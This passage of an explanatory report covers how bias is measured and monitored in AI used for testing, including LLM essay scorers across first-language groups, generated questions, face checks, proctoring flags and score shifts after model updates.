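| Spanish | +0.11 | 42% | 52 |
| Turkish | −0.01 | 36% | 9 |
| Italian | −0.01 | 28% | 5 |
| Telugu | −0.10 | 32% | 7 |
| Chinese | −0.23 | 25% | 83 |
| Arabic | −0.24 | 18% | 30 |
| Japanese | −0.34 | 17% | 50 |
| Korean | −0.34 | 23% | 56 |

Speakers of the four European languages outscored speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean in every band, by 0.33 points on the five-point scale among medium essays, 0.30 among high ones and 0.21 among low ones. Of the essays that human raters considered high, the scorer also rated 86% of those by German speakers as high, but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers.

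This did not show up in overall agreement because the errors offset each other. The scorer placed nearly half of Japanese speakers' high essays too low, but it overrated only 36% of their low essays, compared with 42% for all languages. Comparing kappas by language would have been even more misleading. German speakers had the lowest kappa, 0.531, although they received the most generous scores. Kappa tends to be low when scores vary little, and nearly all the German speakers' essays were medium or high. Casabianca and colleagues suggest comparing kappas by group, but an auditor also needs to check the direction of the errors.

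Gayed ruled out the mix of languages in the fine-tuning data as the cause of the offsets. Korean and Spanish speakers contributed almost the same number of essays, yet their offsets had opposite signs. Chinese speakers contributed the most essays but scored below average. Across the 11 languages, the correlation between the number of essays and the offset was −0.43, which was not significant. This check doesn't cover the much larger body of text on which Google trained Gemma.

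Gayed left two explanations open. The scorer may be biased, reacting to features of writing that the scoring guide doesn't count, such as a way of organising an argument that is common among speakers of one language. Alternatively, the bands may be too broad. If most German speakers' essays in the high band deserved a 5 and most Japanese speakers' essays in that band deserved a 4, an accurate scorer would give the German speakers higher scores. Gayed could not distinguish between these explanations without ETS's original scores or a second human rating of some essays.

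The published figures give considerable support to the idea that the bands are too broad. The offsets closely follow how well each group writes, with a correlation of 0.94 between a group's offset and its share of essays rated high. Hindi and Arabic speakers also fit this pattern, although they belong to neither of the regions Gayed compared. Rater error would add to the effect, as with the speech scores in the previous section.

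By a rough calculation, more than half of the observed gap in the low and medium bands and nearly all of it in the high band could arise this way, and the rest could be bias. The calculation assumes that human scores in each region have a reliability of 0.75 and follow a bell curve that matches the region's shares of low, medium and high essays. A perfectly accurate scorer would then show gaps between the European and East Asian groups of about 0.14 points in the low band, 0.19 in the medium band and 0.27 in the high band.

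An earlier study by Liu, Qi and Lu (2025), which Gayed describes, is somewhat stronger evidence of bias in favour of German speakers. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and tested it on 880 essays from the same collection, written by speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. The model scored all four groups higher than human raters did, with the largest gap for German speakers (SMD +0.29). An imperfect scorer normally pulls a strong group's scores down towards the average, so that effect is unlikely to explain the German speakers' higher scores. But both studies rely on the same ETS ratings. If ETS's raters were slightly harsh on German speakers, any scorer without that tendency would appear to favour them.

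### Little bias in a French certification test

Wilkens and colleagues got a more reassuring result for the Test de connaissance du français, which people take for purposes such as French citizenship and immigration to Canada. They built eight scorers on CamemBERT, a French language model, and most of the scorers also used measured features of the text. They trained and tested them on 27,683 essays, always testing on essays left out of the training data. Using the three measures Loukina and colleagues proposed, they found no bias by sex, task or the language candidates used most in daily life.

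They also tested the scorers on another 961 essays, each scored by 9 to 55 people, which keeps random error in the human scores small. They again found no bias. The best scorer reached a weighted kappa of 0.92 with the human consensus, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for two raters picked at random for each essay.

In the larger set, differences appeared only among 791 essays on which the two human raters had disagreed by two levels. For some scorers, language explained up to 20% of the variation in accuracy and 11% of the conditional score difference. Wilkens and colleagues call this bias small, but 11% is more than the 6.2% that Loukina and colleagues found for their real speech scorer. Chance may account for much of this bias. Each scorer was trained and tested ten times, with about 80 of these essays in each test, and eight language categories would explain about 9% of the variation among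 80 essays by chance.

The French and TOEFL results don't necessarily conflict. The French scorers were trained on thousands of essays rather than 480, and Wilkens and colleagues could compare scores on six levels rather than three broad bands. The samples also covered different languages. The French sample was balanced across Arabic, English, French, Kabyle, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish, with all other languages in a single category, where a penalty for Japanese or Korean speakers could easily go unnoticed. One of the researchers works for France Éducation international, which runs the test and now uses an automated scorer alongside human raters.

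### Changing the style of an answer

Researchers who compare groups always have the problem of finding people who are equally proficient. They can avoid it by editing answers instead, because the two versions of an answer differ only in what the researcher changed. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer three times, once with grammatical errors, once in informal language and once with phrasing typical of non-native speakers.

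Two open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, graded all 240 answers from 1 to 10. The essays lost points even though the prompt told the models to judge only the content and not to penalise grammar, writing style or informal language.

| Change to the essay | Average loss, Llama 3.3 | Average loss, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

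All six losses were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, only one of the 12 comparisons was significant, with Qwen deducting 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics. The models could apparently identify a correct solution in any style, but style affected how they scored an argument.

Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may follow such an instruction better. Still, the vendor in the invented case should run the same test on its own scorer rather than assume that adding a line to its prompt has removed a bias. The test takes little effort to run.

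The test would be stronger with independent human raters. Jadhav and colleagues wrote the answers and set the reference scores themselves, and some essays may have lost a little of their argument in the informal version. An organisation could ask people to score both versions without knowing which is which. If the informal version scores 0.5 points lower with people and 1.5 points lower with the machine, the machine takes off 1 point more than people do.

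The organisation also has to choose changes to features the test isn't meant to measure. Non-native phrasing shouldn't matter in a written nursing examination if the meaning is clear, but grammatical errors should lower the score in an English test, so losing points for them isn't evidence of bias. For an English test, the organisation could instead change the names and places in an essay's examples, or move the essay's main claim from the beginning to the end if the scoring guide accepts either position.

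### Equal averages with unequal precision

A scorer can be right on average for every group and still make larger errors for some. Suppose two candidates from different groups both deserve half a point more than the minimum for admission. The scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 points in the first group and 0.6 in the second. The candidate in the first group has a 5% chance of failing and the candidate in the second has a 20% chance, although the SMD is zero for both groups.

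Gui studied this problem through dependability, the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between candidates:

Φ = (variance between candidates) / (variance between candidates + error variance)

Gui built 24 scorers by combining six language models with four methods of turning their output into a score. Each scorer marked the same 600 essays, two from each of 300 candidates for a Cambridge English examination. The scorers gave similar scores on average, and the choice of scorer accounted for less than 0.5% of the variation in scores. But they often disagreed about individual candidates. The average of all 24 scorers over both essays had a dependability of 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.43 for a single scorer.

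That estimate is a lower bound, because Gui counted all unexplained variation as error. Many of the scorers were also weak, with an average weighted kappa of 0.44, so a commercial scorer would probably do better. Even so, a programme that will use one scorer can't rely on a figure for the average of many.

Gui then divided the essays into three sets by how predictable their word choice was. Dependability for a single essay was 0.88 for the most predictable set, 0.87 for the middle one and 0.84 for the least predictable. The average error was nearly the same, at 1.63, 1.63 and 1.64 points on a 15-point scale. The drop in dependability was small, and under some ways of dividing the essays it could have been due to chance. But reaching a dependability of 0.80 still took 16 scorers for the least predictable set, compared with 12 for the other two.

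These sets are kinds of text, but Gui also cites studies that compared groups of pupils. In 2019, Wilson, Chen and colleagues found that automated scoring needed two essays per genre to reach a reliability of 0.90 for most pupils, and four or five for struggling writers. A 2022 study by Chen, Hebert and Wilson found that machine scores were more reliable than human scores for strong writers but less reliable for struggling writers. A pre-use test should therefore report both the average error and the spread of errors for each group.

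### Searching for groups nobody named

An auditor who compares men with women, and then one topic with another, may find no bias even if the scorer marks down men who write on one particular topic. Checking every combination by hand soon becomes impractical. Debelak (2026) adapted methods for finding biased test questions into FairTree, a program that searches for affected groups automatically.

To check whether errors depend on age, for example, the program sorts the essays by the writer's age. It then adds up the scoring errors one by one:

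W(k) = [(R₁ − R̄) + (R₂ − R̄) + … + (Rₖ − R̄)] / (s√n)

Here R is the machine score minus the human score, R̄ is its average, s its standard deviation and n the number of essays. If age makes no difference, the positive and negative terms roughly cancel and W stays near zero. If the scorer marks down everyone under 15, W falls steadily until that age and then climbs back. When the program checks a single characteristic, W is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.36 from zero. The program applies a stricter limit when it checks several.

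The program repeats the calculation with squared errors to find people whose essays the AI scores inconsistently. It then splits the essays at the clearest break and searches each part again, so it can find a group as specific as boys writing on one topic.

Debelak tested FairTree on simulated scores from 1 to 4. In samples of 800 with a penalty of 0.35 points for boys on one topic, the more sensitive of its two versions found the affected group every time. In samples of 500 essays, the program detected a difference of 0.25 points 91% of the time when it affected 100 people, but only 32% of the time when it affected 50. The program also sometimes attributed a penalty to the wrong characteristic. When boys and girls tended to choose different topics and only the topic caused a penalty, it correctly identified the cause in just two-thirds of the simulations.

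An organisation should treat any bias FairTree finds as provisional until it has checked for it on new essays. FairTree compares machine scores with human scores without matching people by proficiency, so it can flag a highly proficient group only because an imperfect scoring model pulls high scores down. It can also search only the characteristics on record, so few testing organisations could use it to look for bias against, for example, people with undiagnosed dyslexia.

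### What a pass does not establish

Passing a bias test covers only the questions and candidates in the sample. Gui's scorers, trained on exam papers from 2000, ranked candidates about as consistently on papers from 2001. But their scores shifted by an average of 1.64 points out of 15, about five times as much as the human marks did. If candidates in different countries take different versions of a test, a shift like this can create a score difference between groups, even if the scorer passed on the original version.

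The same model can also be more lenient on one examination than on a similar one. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues used language models to score trial examinations in Estonia (*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, 2026). On a 27-point scale, GPT-4.1's scores were on average 1.7 points higher than human raters' scores in year 9 and 4.7 points higher in year 12. A stricter prompt reduced the year 12 difference only to 4.3 points. These averages cover whole year groups, so they do not show whether the model is biased between groups of pupils, but they suggest that an organisation needs to repeat the bias test for each examination.

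Pilot essays can also differ from those written in a real examination. In the Estonian trial, some pupils didn't take the task seriously and wrote only a title or a few words. Candidates in a real examination try harder, and some prepare specifically for the scorer. If access to coaching differs between groups, a bias can appear that no pilot could have revealed.

Finding no significant difference in a small group is weak evidence of fairness. With 50 essays and an SMD of zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.20 to +0.20, so the group's true SMD could still be well beyond the 0.10 limit. An organisation has stronger evidence if the whole interval lies within the limit. Even then, the result shows only that the scorer agrees with the human raters, who may share a prejudice.

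Reading individual essays can reveal problems that no group comparison would detect. When Wilkens and colleagues looked at their scorers' worst errors, they found an essay whose writer had repeatedly typed "è" instead of "e". A native speaker could read it easily, but the scorer got its level badly wrong. The researchers suggest that the writer's keyboard, or an eye condition nobody had noted at registration, may have caused the typing error.

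## How is bias found in AI that writes questions, checks identity or watches candidates?

An auditor can test an essay scorer by comparing its scores with those of human raters. Question generators, face-matching systems and cheating detectors don't score anyone, so they need other tests. They also do a different kind of harm. A generated question may depend on knowledge that one group is less likely to have, a face check may reject a genuine candidate, and a cheating detector may flag an honest one as cheating.

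Candidates' answers show whether a question is biased. For identity checks and proctoring, the auditor has to count errors in each group, which is difficult because nobody knows for certain which candidates cheated.

### Reviewing questions before candidates see them

According to its technical manual, Duolingo (2025) first screens AI-written questions with automatic filters that remove obviously unacceptable content, such as terms for specific acts of violence. Subject experts then check the language and the facts. Finally, two or three people with varied backgrounds look for anything that requires specialised or culture-specific knowledge, or that might offend or distract a candidate. Duolingo edits the questions they object to, or drops them if the problem is too extensive to fix.

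In *Identifying Fairness Issues in Automatically Generated Testing Content*, ETS researchers Stowe, Longwill and colleagues (2024) collected 601 texts that GPT-4 wrote for an English test and reviewers rejected. Content experts found fairness problems in 118 of them (19.6%). Of these, 57 required irrelevant knowledge or skills and 74 were likely to provoke strong emotions, including 13 that did both. In an example of the first problem, a question asks whether someone went to one of the Eras Tour shows, and the correct reply mentions Taylor Swift. A candidate with good English who has never heard of the tour could get it wrong. The 19.6% applies only to rejected texts, so the rate among everything GPT-4 wrote could be quite different.

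Stowe and colleagues also built automatic filters to find these problems. They scored the filters by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of problem texts that a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The best filter scored 0.79 on familiar types of question, but no filter scored above 0.46 on types held back from development. Part of this drop arose because half of the familiar texts had a fairness problem but only 15 of the 66 unfamiliar ones did, so the filters had more chances to raise false alarms on the unfamiliar texts. Newer models may do better, but a programme that adds a new type of question should test its filter again.

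Human reviewers also miss some biased questions. Duolingo (2025) summarised a study in which its researchers compared reviewers' judgements with differential item functioning (DIF) in candidates' answers. Reviewers were better at spotting questions that favoured one gender than questions that favoured one nationality. One writing prompt about academic preferences favoured Chinese candidates, although the researchers saw nothing in it that they would have flagged.

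### Checking candidates' answers

Duolingo looks for DIF with regression, which can examine several characteristics at once. A standard version for one group is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃(θ × G)

where P is the chance of a correct answer, θ is the candidate's estimated proficiency and G is 1 for members of group A and 0 for everyone else. If the question treats both groups alike, β₂ and β₃ are zero. Suppose instead that β₂ is −0.6 and β₃ is zero. Where other candidates have a 70% chance of answering correctly, equally proficient members of group A have a 56% chance. If β₃ isn't zero, the gap changes with proficiency, so a question might disadvantage only the strongest members of group A.

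Including several characteristics in the analysis helps to avoid attributing bias to the wrong one. If speakers of one language are younger than other candidates, a question about mortgages may appear biased against speakers of that language when the cause is age. Duolingo also compares age groups within each gender, and checks whether screen size affects answers to questions with images.

According to Burstein and colleagues, Duolingo sends flagged questions back for fairness review. It keeps a question if experts consider the difference fair and relevant to English proficiency, or if the effect on scores is minor. It revises or retires questions with large, unjustified differences. Its description of this step doesn't include a threshold for a large difference or the number of questions retired.

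AI generation makes this analysis harder because each question gets fewer answers. Duolingo has so many questions that two candidates are unlikely to share even one, which is good for security. But if 1,000 people answer a question and 3% speak a particular language, the analyst has only 30 answers from that group. The analyst can pool questions that share a topic or came from the same prompt, and test them together.

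A field test in Poland suggests that this would be worthwhile. In *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write questions for TIMSS, an international study of mathematics and science achievement. They corrected minor errors and removed repeats but otherwise left the AI's wording alone. They then gave fourth-grade pupils a mixture of AI-written and original questions, and analysed 96 AI-written and 95 original ones.

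Four science questions showed gender DIF, two AI-written and two original. The three that favoured boys were all about electrical conductivity, and the one that favoured girls was about staying healthy. The AI-written questions were no worse than the originals for gender DIF, although they had more of other problems, such as unsuitable difficulty. But the researchers checked only gender. Because they corrected for testing about 95 science questions at once, a question needed a p-value of roughly 0.0005 or less to be flagged, so the analysis could easily have missed smaller differences.

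GPT-4o also repeatedly wrote about the same subjects, including electrical conductivity. A generator that does this could fill a test with questions that each favour boys too slightly to be flagged. The total score would then favour boys too, so comparing boys and girls with the same total score would hide the bias.

### What the wording can predict

Predicting DIF before anyone answers a question would save a programme time and protect candidates. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained language models to do this from the text of 42,180 English and mathematics questions. Pupils had already answered these questions in US state tests, so the researchers could compare the predictions with the real results.

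| Groups compared | Average answers per question from the first group | Variation in DIF that the model explained |
|---|---|---|
| Girls and boys | 1,323 | 32% |
| Asian and White pupils | 253 | 20% |
| Hispanic and White pupils | 1,014 | 16% |
| Poorer and better-off pupils | 1,404 | 12% |
| Black and White pupils | 244 | 11% |
| Pupils with and without disabilities | 324 | 11% |
| English learners and other pupils | 438 | 8% |
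| Native American and White pupils | 166 | 4% |

The predictions were worst for some of the groups that most need them. DIF varied more between questions for English learners than for any other group, yet the model explained only 8% of that variation. It explained almost none of the variation for Native American pupils, who had the fewest answers per question, which makes ordinary DIF analysis difficult. A shortage of data doesn't account for all the poor results, because the comparison of Hispanic and White pupils had nearly as much data as the comparison of girls and boys, but the model explained only half as much of the variation.

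Maeda and Lu also identified the words that most influenced the predictions. Names such as "John", "Karen" and "Aaron" tended to favour White pupils, and a question writer could easily change them. But many of the words reflected the skill being tested. "Summarize" favoured girls, probably because it often appears in writing questions and girls tend to write better than boys with the same overall score. That difference would remain if the word were replaced, and removing the writing questions would change what the test measures.

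Another idea is to have language models answer the questions while playing people from different groups. *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, presented at a conference in April 2026, reports trying this with a depression questionnaire and four models, including GPT-4o. The simulated answers showed gender DIF, but the patterns differed from those in human data. The result doesn't rule the method out, because the models were old and the questionnaire wasn't an ability test.

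### False alarms and refused logins

For security tools, an auditor needs two rates for each group:

failure rate = genuine candidates refused / all genuine candidates

false alarm rate = honest candidates flagged / all honest candidates

Suppose a face check refuses 4% of genuine candidates in group A and 1% in group B. Genuine candidates in group A are four times as likely to be locked out, yet the impact ratio would be close to 1, as it is on an easy test, because it compares acceptance rates of 96% and 99%. An audit of a security tool should therefore compare error rates rather than success rates.

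The failure rate is the easier of the two to measure. A testing organisation can have staff confirm people's identities at a test centre and then run the face check on them. It should count every failed attempt, including those by people who got in later or gave up. The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* describes a law student, Areeb Khan, who tried to log in to a practice bar exam during the pandemic. The software, Examplify, failed to identify him and gave poor lighting as the reason. More light didn't help, even in the brightest room of his apartment, and Khan began to suspect that his dark skin was the cause. An auditor who relied on the software's explanation would have recorded a lighting problem and could have missed possible bias.

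Outsiders can sometimes test this software without the vendor's help. Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) reverse engineered four proctoring programs used in US law schools and state bar exams. An auditor with access to the face-matching component can run it on photographs of people whose identity and skin tone are known.

False alarms are harder to count because candidates who cheat don't usually admit it, so the best-known study compared how often software flagged different groups. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes and colleagues, 2022) examined one exam in each of four university courses, with 357 students in total, and classified the students' skin tone from photographs. The software was significantly more likely to flag Black students and students with darker skin for review. Men and women had similar rates overall, but women with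 the darkest skin were far more likely to be flagged than lighter-skinned women or men of any skin tone.

This doesn't prove that the false alarm rates differed, since the researchers didn't know who had cheated. But such software often flags a session when it can't detect a face, which is a more plausible explanation than a difference in honesty. The study covers one program as it worked several years ago, so it can't be used to estimate the error rate of a current product. A vendor that has since improved its face detection should be able to show the rates for each skin tone before and after the change.

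To measure false alarms directly, an organisation can pay volunteers to take a practice test and follow the rules. Every flag is then a false alarm. The organisation needs about 2,300 sessions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false alarm rates of 1% and 2%.

### Disability and assistive technology

Proctoring software looks for unusual behaviour, which can include behaviour caused by a disability. A candidate with a tic may keep looking away from the screen, and one who dictates answers will have unusual typing patterns. Duolingo (2024) lists keystrokes and mouse movements among the data it examines, and its software scans recordings for more than 150 kinds of evidence.

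With so many checks, small error rates add up. Suppose each of 150 checks wrongly flags one honest session in 1,000, independently of the others. About 14% of honest sessions would then get at least one flag. If a candidate's tremor raises the error rate of ten of those checks to 2%, that candidate's chance of at least one false flag rises to about 29%.

In Duolingo's summary of their conference talks, the company's researchers acknowledge that gaze varies between cultures and neurotypes (for instance, between autistic people and others) and say they design their systems to allow for this. The summary gives no flag rates for any of these groups, so outsiders can't tell how well the design works.

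Testing organisations often lack the data to calculate such rates themselves. They may know that a candidate has a disability only if the candidate asked for an accommodation, such as extra time. The same summary reports that candidates from countries with little disability support are less likely to ask, even when an accommodation might help them. An audit that relied on these requests would count many disabled candidates as non-disabled and underestimate the difference between the groups.

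Few organisations could recruit 2,300 volunteers with a particular disability, but smaller tests can find serious faults. A volunteer who uses a screen reader can take one practice test with it and, if they are able to, another without it. The auditor then compares the flags from the two tests. The auditor should also check that the test opens at all. Duolingo now requires its own secure application instead of an ordinary browser, and software that blocks other programs to prevent cheating could also block assistive technology.

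### Speech recognition and detectors of AI-written text

In a speaking test, speech recognition turns the recording into text for the scorer, and its mistakes may look like the candidate's. Duolingo also uses the system's confidence in its transcription to measure how intelligible the speaker is. If the system was trained on little Bengali-accented English, it may assign low confidence to speech that people understand easily. Follow-up questions in Duolingo's interactive speaking task depend partly on what the candidate has said, so a transcription error could change the next question.

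The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

To check speech recognition for bias, people transcribe a sample of recordings, and the auditor compares the system's error rates across first-language groups whose speech human raters consider equally clear. Unequal error rates don't always lead to unequal scores, because the scorer may not depend on the words the system got wrong. The auditor can check this by scoring each answer from both the machine's transcript and the human one. If the human transcript raises one group's scores more than another's, speech recognition contributes to the bias. The auditor has to test the confidence measure separately, by comparing it with human ratings of intelligibility.

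One type of text detector, the plagiarism detector, looks for passages that match other texts. Burstein and colleagues describe how Duolingo compares essays with internet content and earlier candidates' answers, then shows proctors the matching passages. They point out that some overlap is innocent and concede that these detectors may be biased, but they give no error rates by first language. Learners who have memorised the same stock phrases from a textbook are an obvious group to check.

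A detector of AI-written text estimates from an essay's style how likely it is that a machine wrote it, usually with no matching source as evidence. Many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, so language learners risk being wrongly flagged because they tend to rely on common words and familiar phrases. The proctor may see little more than a probability, which the candidate has almost no way to disprove.

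An AI-text detector's false alarms are easy to measure because anything written before about 2020 was almost certainly written by a person. The TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007 that Gayed used to test a scorer would work well, with 1,100 essays for each of 11 first languages. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of a group's essays, the standard error would be about 0.3 percentage points, so the audit could pick up small differences between languages. The auditor would need to confirm that the detector wasn't trained on these essays, and should add recent essays written under supervision.

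### Does human review remove the bias?

Testing organisations often answer concerns about security software by saying that a person makes the final decision. At Duolingo, a proctor watches the whole recording, and some cases go to a senior proctor. This certainly protects many honest candidates, but it doesn't necessarily make the outcome equal:

wrongful penalty rate = false alarm rate × share of false alarms that reviewers uphold

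Suppose the software flags 10% of honest candidates in group A and 4% in group B, and reviewers dismiss nine out of ten false alarms in both groups. They would wrongly penalise 1% of honest candidates in group A and 0.4% in group B. Review would prevent 90% of wrongful penalties, but group A's risk would still be two and a half times group B's. To equalise the risk, reviewers would have to dismiss a larger share of false alarms in group A than in group B.

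Duolingo reported in 2024 that proctors found malicious behaviour in 93.6% of the sessions that its plagiarism detector had flagged. This suggests that the detector is usually right, but the proctors had seen its flags and the matching text, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. The figure also covers all candidates together, so the error rate for one group could be much higher. For example, if 500 of 10,000 flagged sessions came from group A and proctors dismissed 150 of them, 30% of group A's flags would be wrong, but the overall figure could still be 93.6%.

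Duolingo also claims that its process eliminates proctor bias, partly because its proctors are anonymous. Anonymity makes it harder to bribe or threaten a proctor, but the proctor can still see the candidate's face and home and hear their accent, the things most likely to trigger prejudice.

An organisation can test its reviewers by giving them a mix of flagged recordings, unflagged recordings and sessions staged by honest volunteers, without revealing which are which. If reviewers clear a session when they don't know about the flag but uphold the flag when they do, they are deferring to the software. To test for prejudice, the organisation can attach the same essay and plagiarism match to recordings of different people and see whether reviewers' decisions change. Because only the person differs, this test needs far fewer sessions than comparing ordinary candidates.

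## How is bias detected once a system is in use?

After a scorer passes its audit, the model, the questions and the candidates can all change. In the invented English test, the language model company may update its model without telling anyone. The testing organisation will introduce new essay questions, and an agreement with universities in another country may bring thousands of candidates whose first language was rare in the audit. Candidates also adapt by learning essay templates from coaching schools, and some who test at home may get an AI system to write for them.

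A new mix of candidates can change a group's standardised mean difference (SMD) even if the scorer stays the same. An imperfect scorer pulls strong groups' scores down towards the average, giving an expected SMD of (r − 1) × z, where r is the correlation between machine and human scores and z is the group's human average in standard deviations above the overall average. If r is 0.75 and z rises from 0.4 to 0.8 because better-prepared people have started to apply, the expected SMD goes from −0.10 to −0.20. The organisation could wrongly attribute this change to a model update and spend weeks looking for one.

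If the scorer rewards memorised phrases that human raters discount, the SMD rises for groups with more access to coaching. An essay written entirely by AI may not change the SMD, because human raters will probably give it a high score too. A better sign of AI writing is an essay score well above the same person's score in a supervised speaking test.

### How much do scores move when the model changes?

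*Large language models and automated essay scoring of English language learner writing* (Pack, Barrett and Escalante, 2024) provided an early warning. In Gayed's summary of the evidence from that period, GPT-4 agreed most closely with human raters, but its correlation with their scores fell between two dates.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured the effect on a larger scale. Twelve language models scored 977 practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving examination, three times each. In all five pairs of older and newer models on the panel, switching to the newer model shifted the average score by more than chance could explain.

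| Change of model | Shift in average score (scale of 0 to 1,000) | Correlation with human scores | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

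The drop of 133 points equals 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, yet the correlation with human raters rose slightly. An organisation that monitored only the correlation would have missed the drop. Weighted kappa changed in most cases, but it doesn't show whether scores rose or fell. One Sonnet update made scores more generous and the next made them much harsher, so the direction isn't predictable.

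Sunkavalli chose the versions deliberately, so these results show how much an update can change scores, not how often suppliers update models without notice. The provider did block Sunkavalli's access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had three open models and their successors score machine-learning research proposals. They used fixed copies of the models so that changes on a supplier's servers could not affect the results. Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each one. An examination scorer that failed this way would give every group almost the same average and pass rate, so the impact ratio would be close to 1 and the test would appear to have become fairer.

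Neither study compared groups of writers. But in Zhang and Yang's main pool of proposals, the newer Gemma model was stricter than its predecessor at some quality levels and more lenient at others. If an essay scorer changed like that, scores would shift by different amounts for groups with different average proficiency. Switching to another type of scorer can also alter group differences, as Huang and Wilson found for English learners.

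### A monitoring routine

The cheapest check is to re-run a fixed set of benchmark essays and compare the new scores with the old ones. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the organisation should run the benchmark every day of live scoring, as well as before each test window and after any announced update. It should keep the essays secret and include enough from each group it wants to compare.

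The organisation also has to know how much scores vary when nothing has changed. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), researchers had four OpenAI models grade the same 23 students' programming assignments five times. With GPT-5 mini, one student's total varied by 6.5 points between runs. Without the repeated runs, the researchers could have mistaken ordinary variation for the effect of an update.

Twenty benchmark essays are enough to catch a large shift. In Sunkavalli's data, a set of that size had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four largest shifts, but the 19-point shift needed about 100 essays. The analyst should compare the spread and rank order of the scores as well as the average. Zhang and Yang propose using about 200 model calls to check first whether the scores have bunched together, then whether the ranking has changed by more than ordinary variation, and only then whether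 the average has changed. A stable average can hide changes. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) reports that when Google's Gemini was given the same 12 classification tasks seven weeks apart, its overall accuracy held steady but it got different tasks right.

During each test window, human raters score a random sample of live essays without seeing the machine's scores. Programmes typically double-score 10 to 20% of answers, according to Palermo's *The Quest for Consistency*. The sample must be random within each group, though the organisation can take a larger share from small groups. Texas also sends human raters the answers that its scoring engine marks as "low confidence" (The Texas Tribune, 2024). An analyst should leave those answers out of the group comparisons because they are unusually hard to score. Human raters' standards can also drift, which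 the pre-scored answers mixed into their work should reveal.

Palermo warns against correcting only the sampled essays. Two candidates might write equally good essays and both get a 0, but only the one in the sample would have a chance of a higher score. If the organisation sampled some groups more heavily, it would give those groups more chances for a correction. It should use the sample to find the problem, then apply any remedy to everyone affected.

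After each window, the analyst calculates every group's standardized mean difference (SMD) and the differences between groups at equal proficiency, and does so separately for new essay questions. Comparing these results with the benchmark helps identify the cause of any bias.

| What changed | Benchmark essays | Live essays scored by people |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updated the model | Scores shift | SMDs usually shift |
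| Different or newly coached candidates | No shift | SMDs shift for some groups |
| New essay questions | No shift | SMDs shift on those questions |
| Human raters became harsher | No shift | SMDs rise, and pre-scored answers get lower human scores |

The analyst also repeats the differential item functioning (DIF) analysis, because a question can become biased after passing review. If a coaching company in one country publishes a question, candidates there will find it easier than equally proficient candidates elsewhere. When a question gets few answers per window, the analyst needs to combine data from several windows, but should also check the latest answers separately, because averaging over a long period hides a recent leak.

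Control limits help distinguish real changes from chance. Suppose an organisation checks ten groups in each of four windows a year. If it investigates every SMD more than two standard errors from the baseline, it will have about two false alarms a year. Limits of three standard errors reduce this to about one a decade, but they are slower to detect small lasting changes. For a group with 50 human-scored essays per window, the standard error is 0.10, and a lasting drop of 0.10 would take an average of 44 windows, or 11 years, to detect with the wider limits.

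A cumulative sum finds such a drop sooner because it adds up the evidence from successive windows:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + (baseline SMD − SMDₜ) / se − 0.5)

C starts at zero and grows when a group keeps scoring below its baseline. The 0.5 stops ordinary variation from accumulating. If the organisation investigates when C passes 4, it will detect the same drop after about eight windows on average. Each group will cause a false alarm about once every 340 windows. A second sum, with the baseline and current SMD swapped, detects rises.

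### How many essays reveal a shift of 0.10?

Suppose the testing organisation wants an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.10 in one group's SMD within a single window, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. It needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2(1 − r) / 0.10²

human-scored essays from that group. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen false alarm rate and chance of detection, and r is the correlation between machine and human scores. If r is 0.75 and both sets of scores have the same spread, n is 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 392.

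This assumes a large audit has already established the baseline. If the baseline comes from an equally small sample in an earlier window, the organisation needs 784 essays in each window, because both results contain random error.

The organisation has human scores for one essay in ten, so it would reach 392 human-scored essays only for a language with at least 3,920 candidates per window. For a language with 500 candidates, it has 50 such essays, which give it a 17% chance of detecting the change. It could pay raters to score 392 of the 500 essays, or use the cumulative sum and accept a delay of about eight windows.

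An audit needs fewer essays if it uses benchmark essays, because the analyst compares two machine scores for the same essay. In Sunkavalli's data, the standard deviation of the change in an essay's score ranged from 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair of models. With that variation, between 55 and 260 benchmark essays per group would be enough to detect a shift of 0.10 standard deviations, which was about 18 points. Sunkavalli averaged three scores for each essay, so an organisation that scores each essay once may need more. Benchmark essays also can't reveal bias that comes from new questions or new candidates.

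### Appeals and complaints

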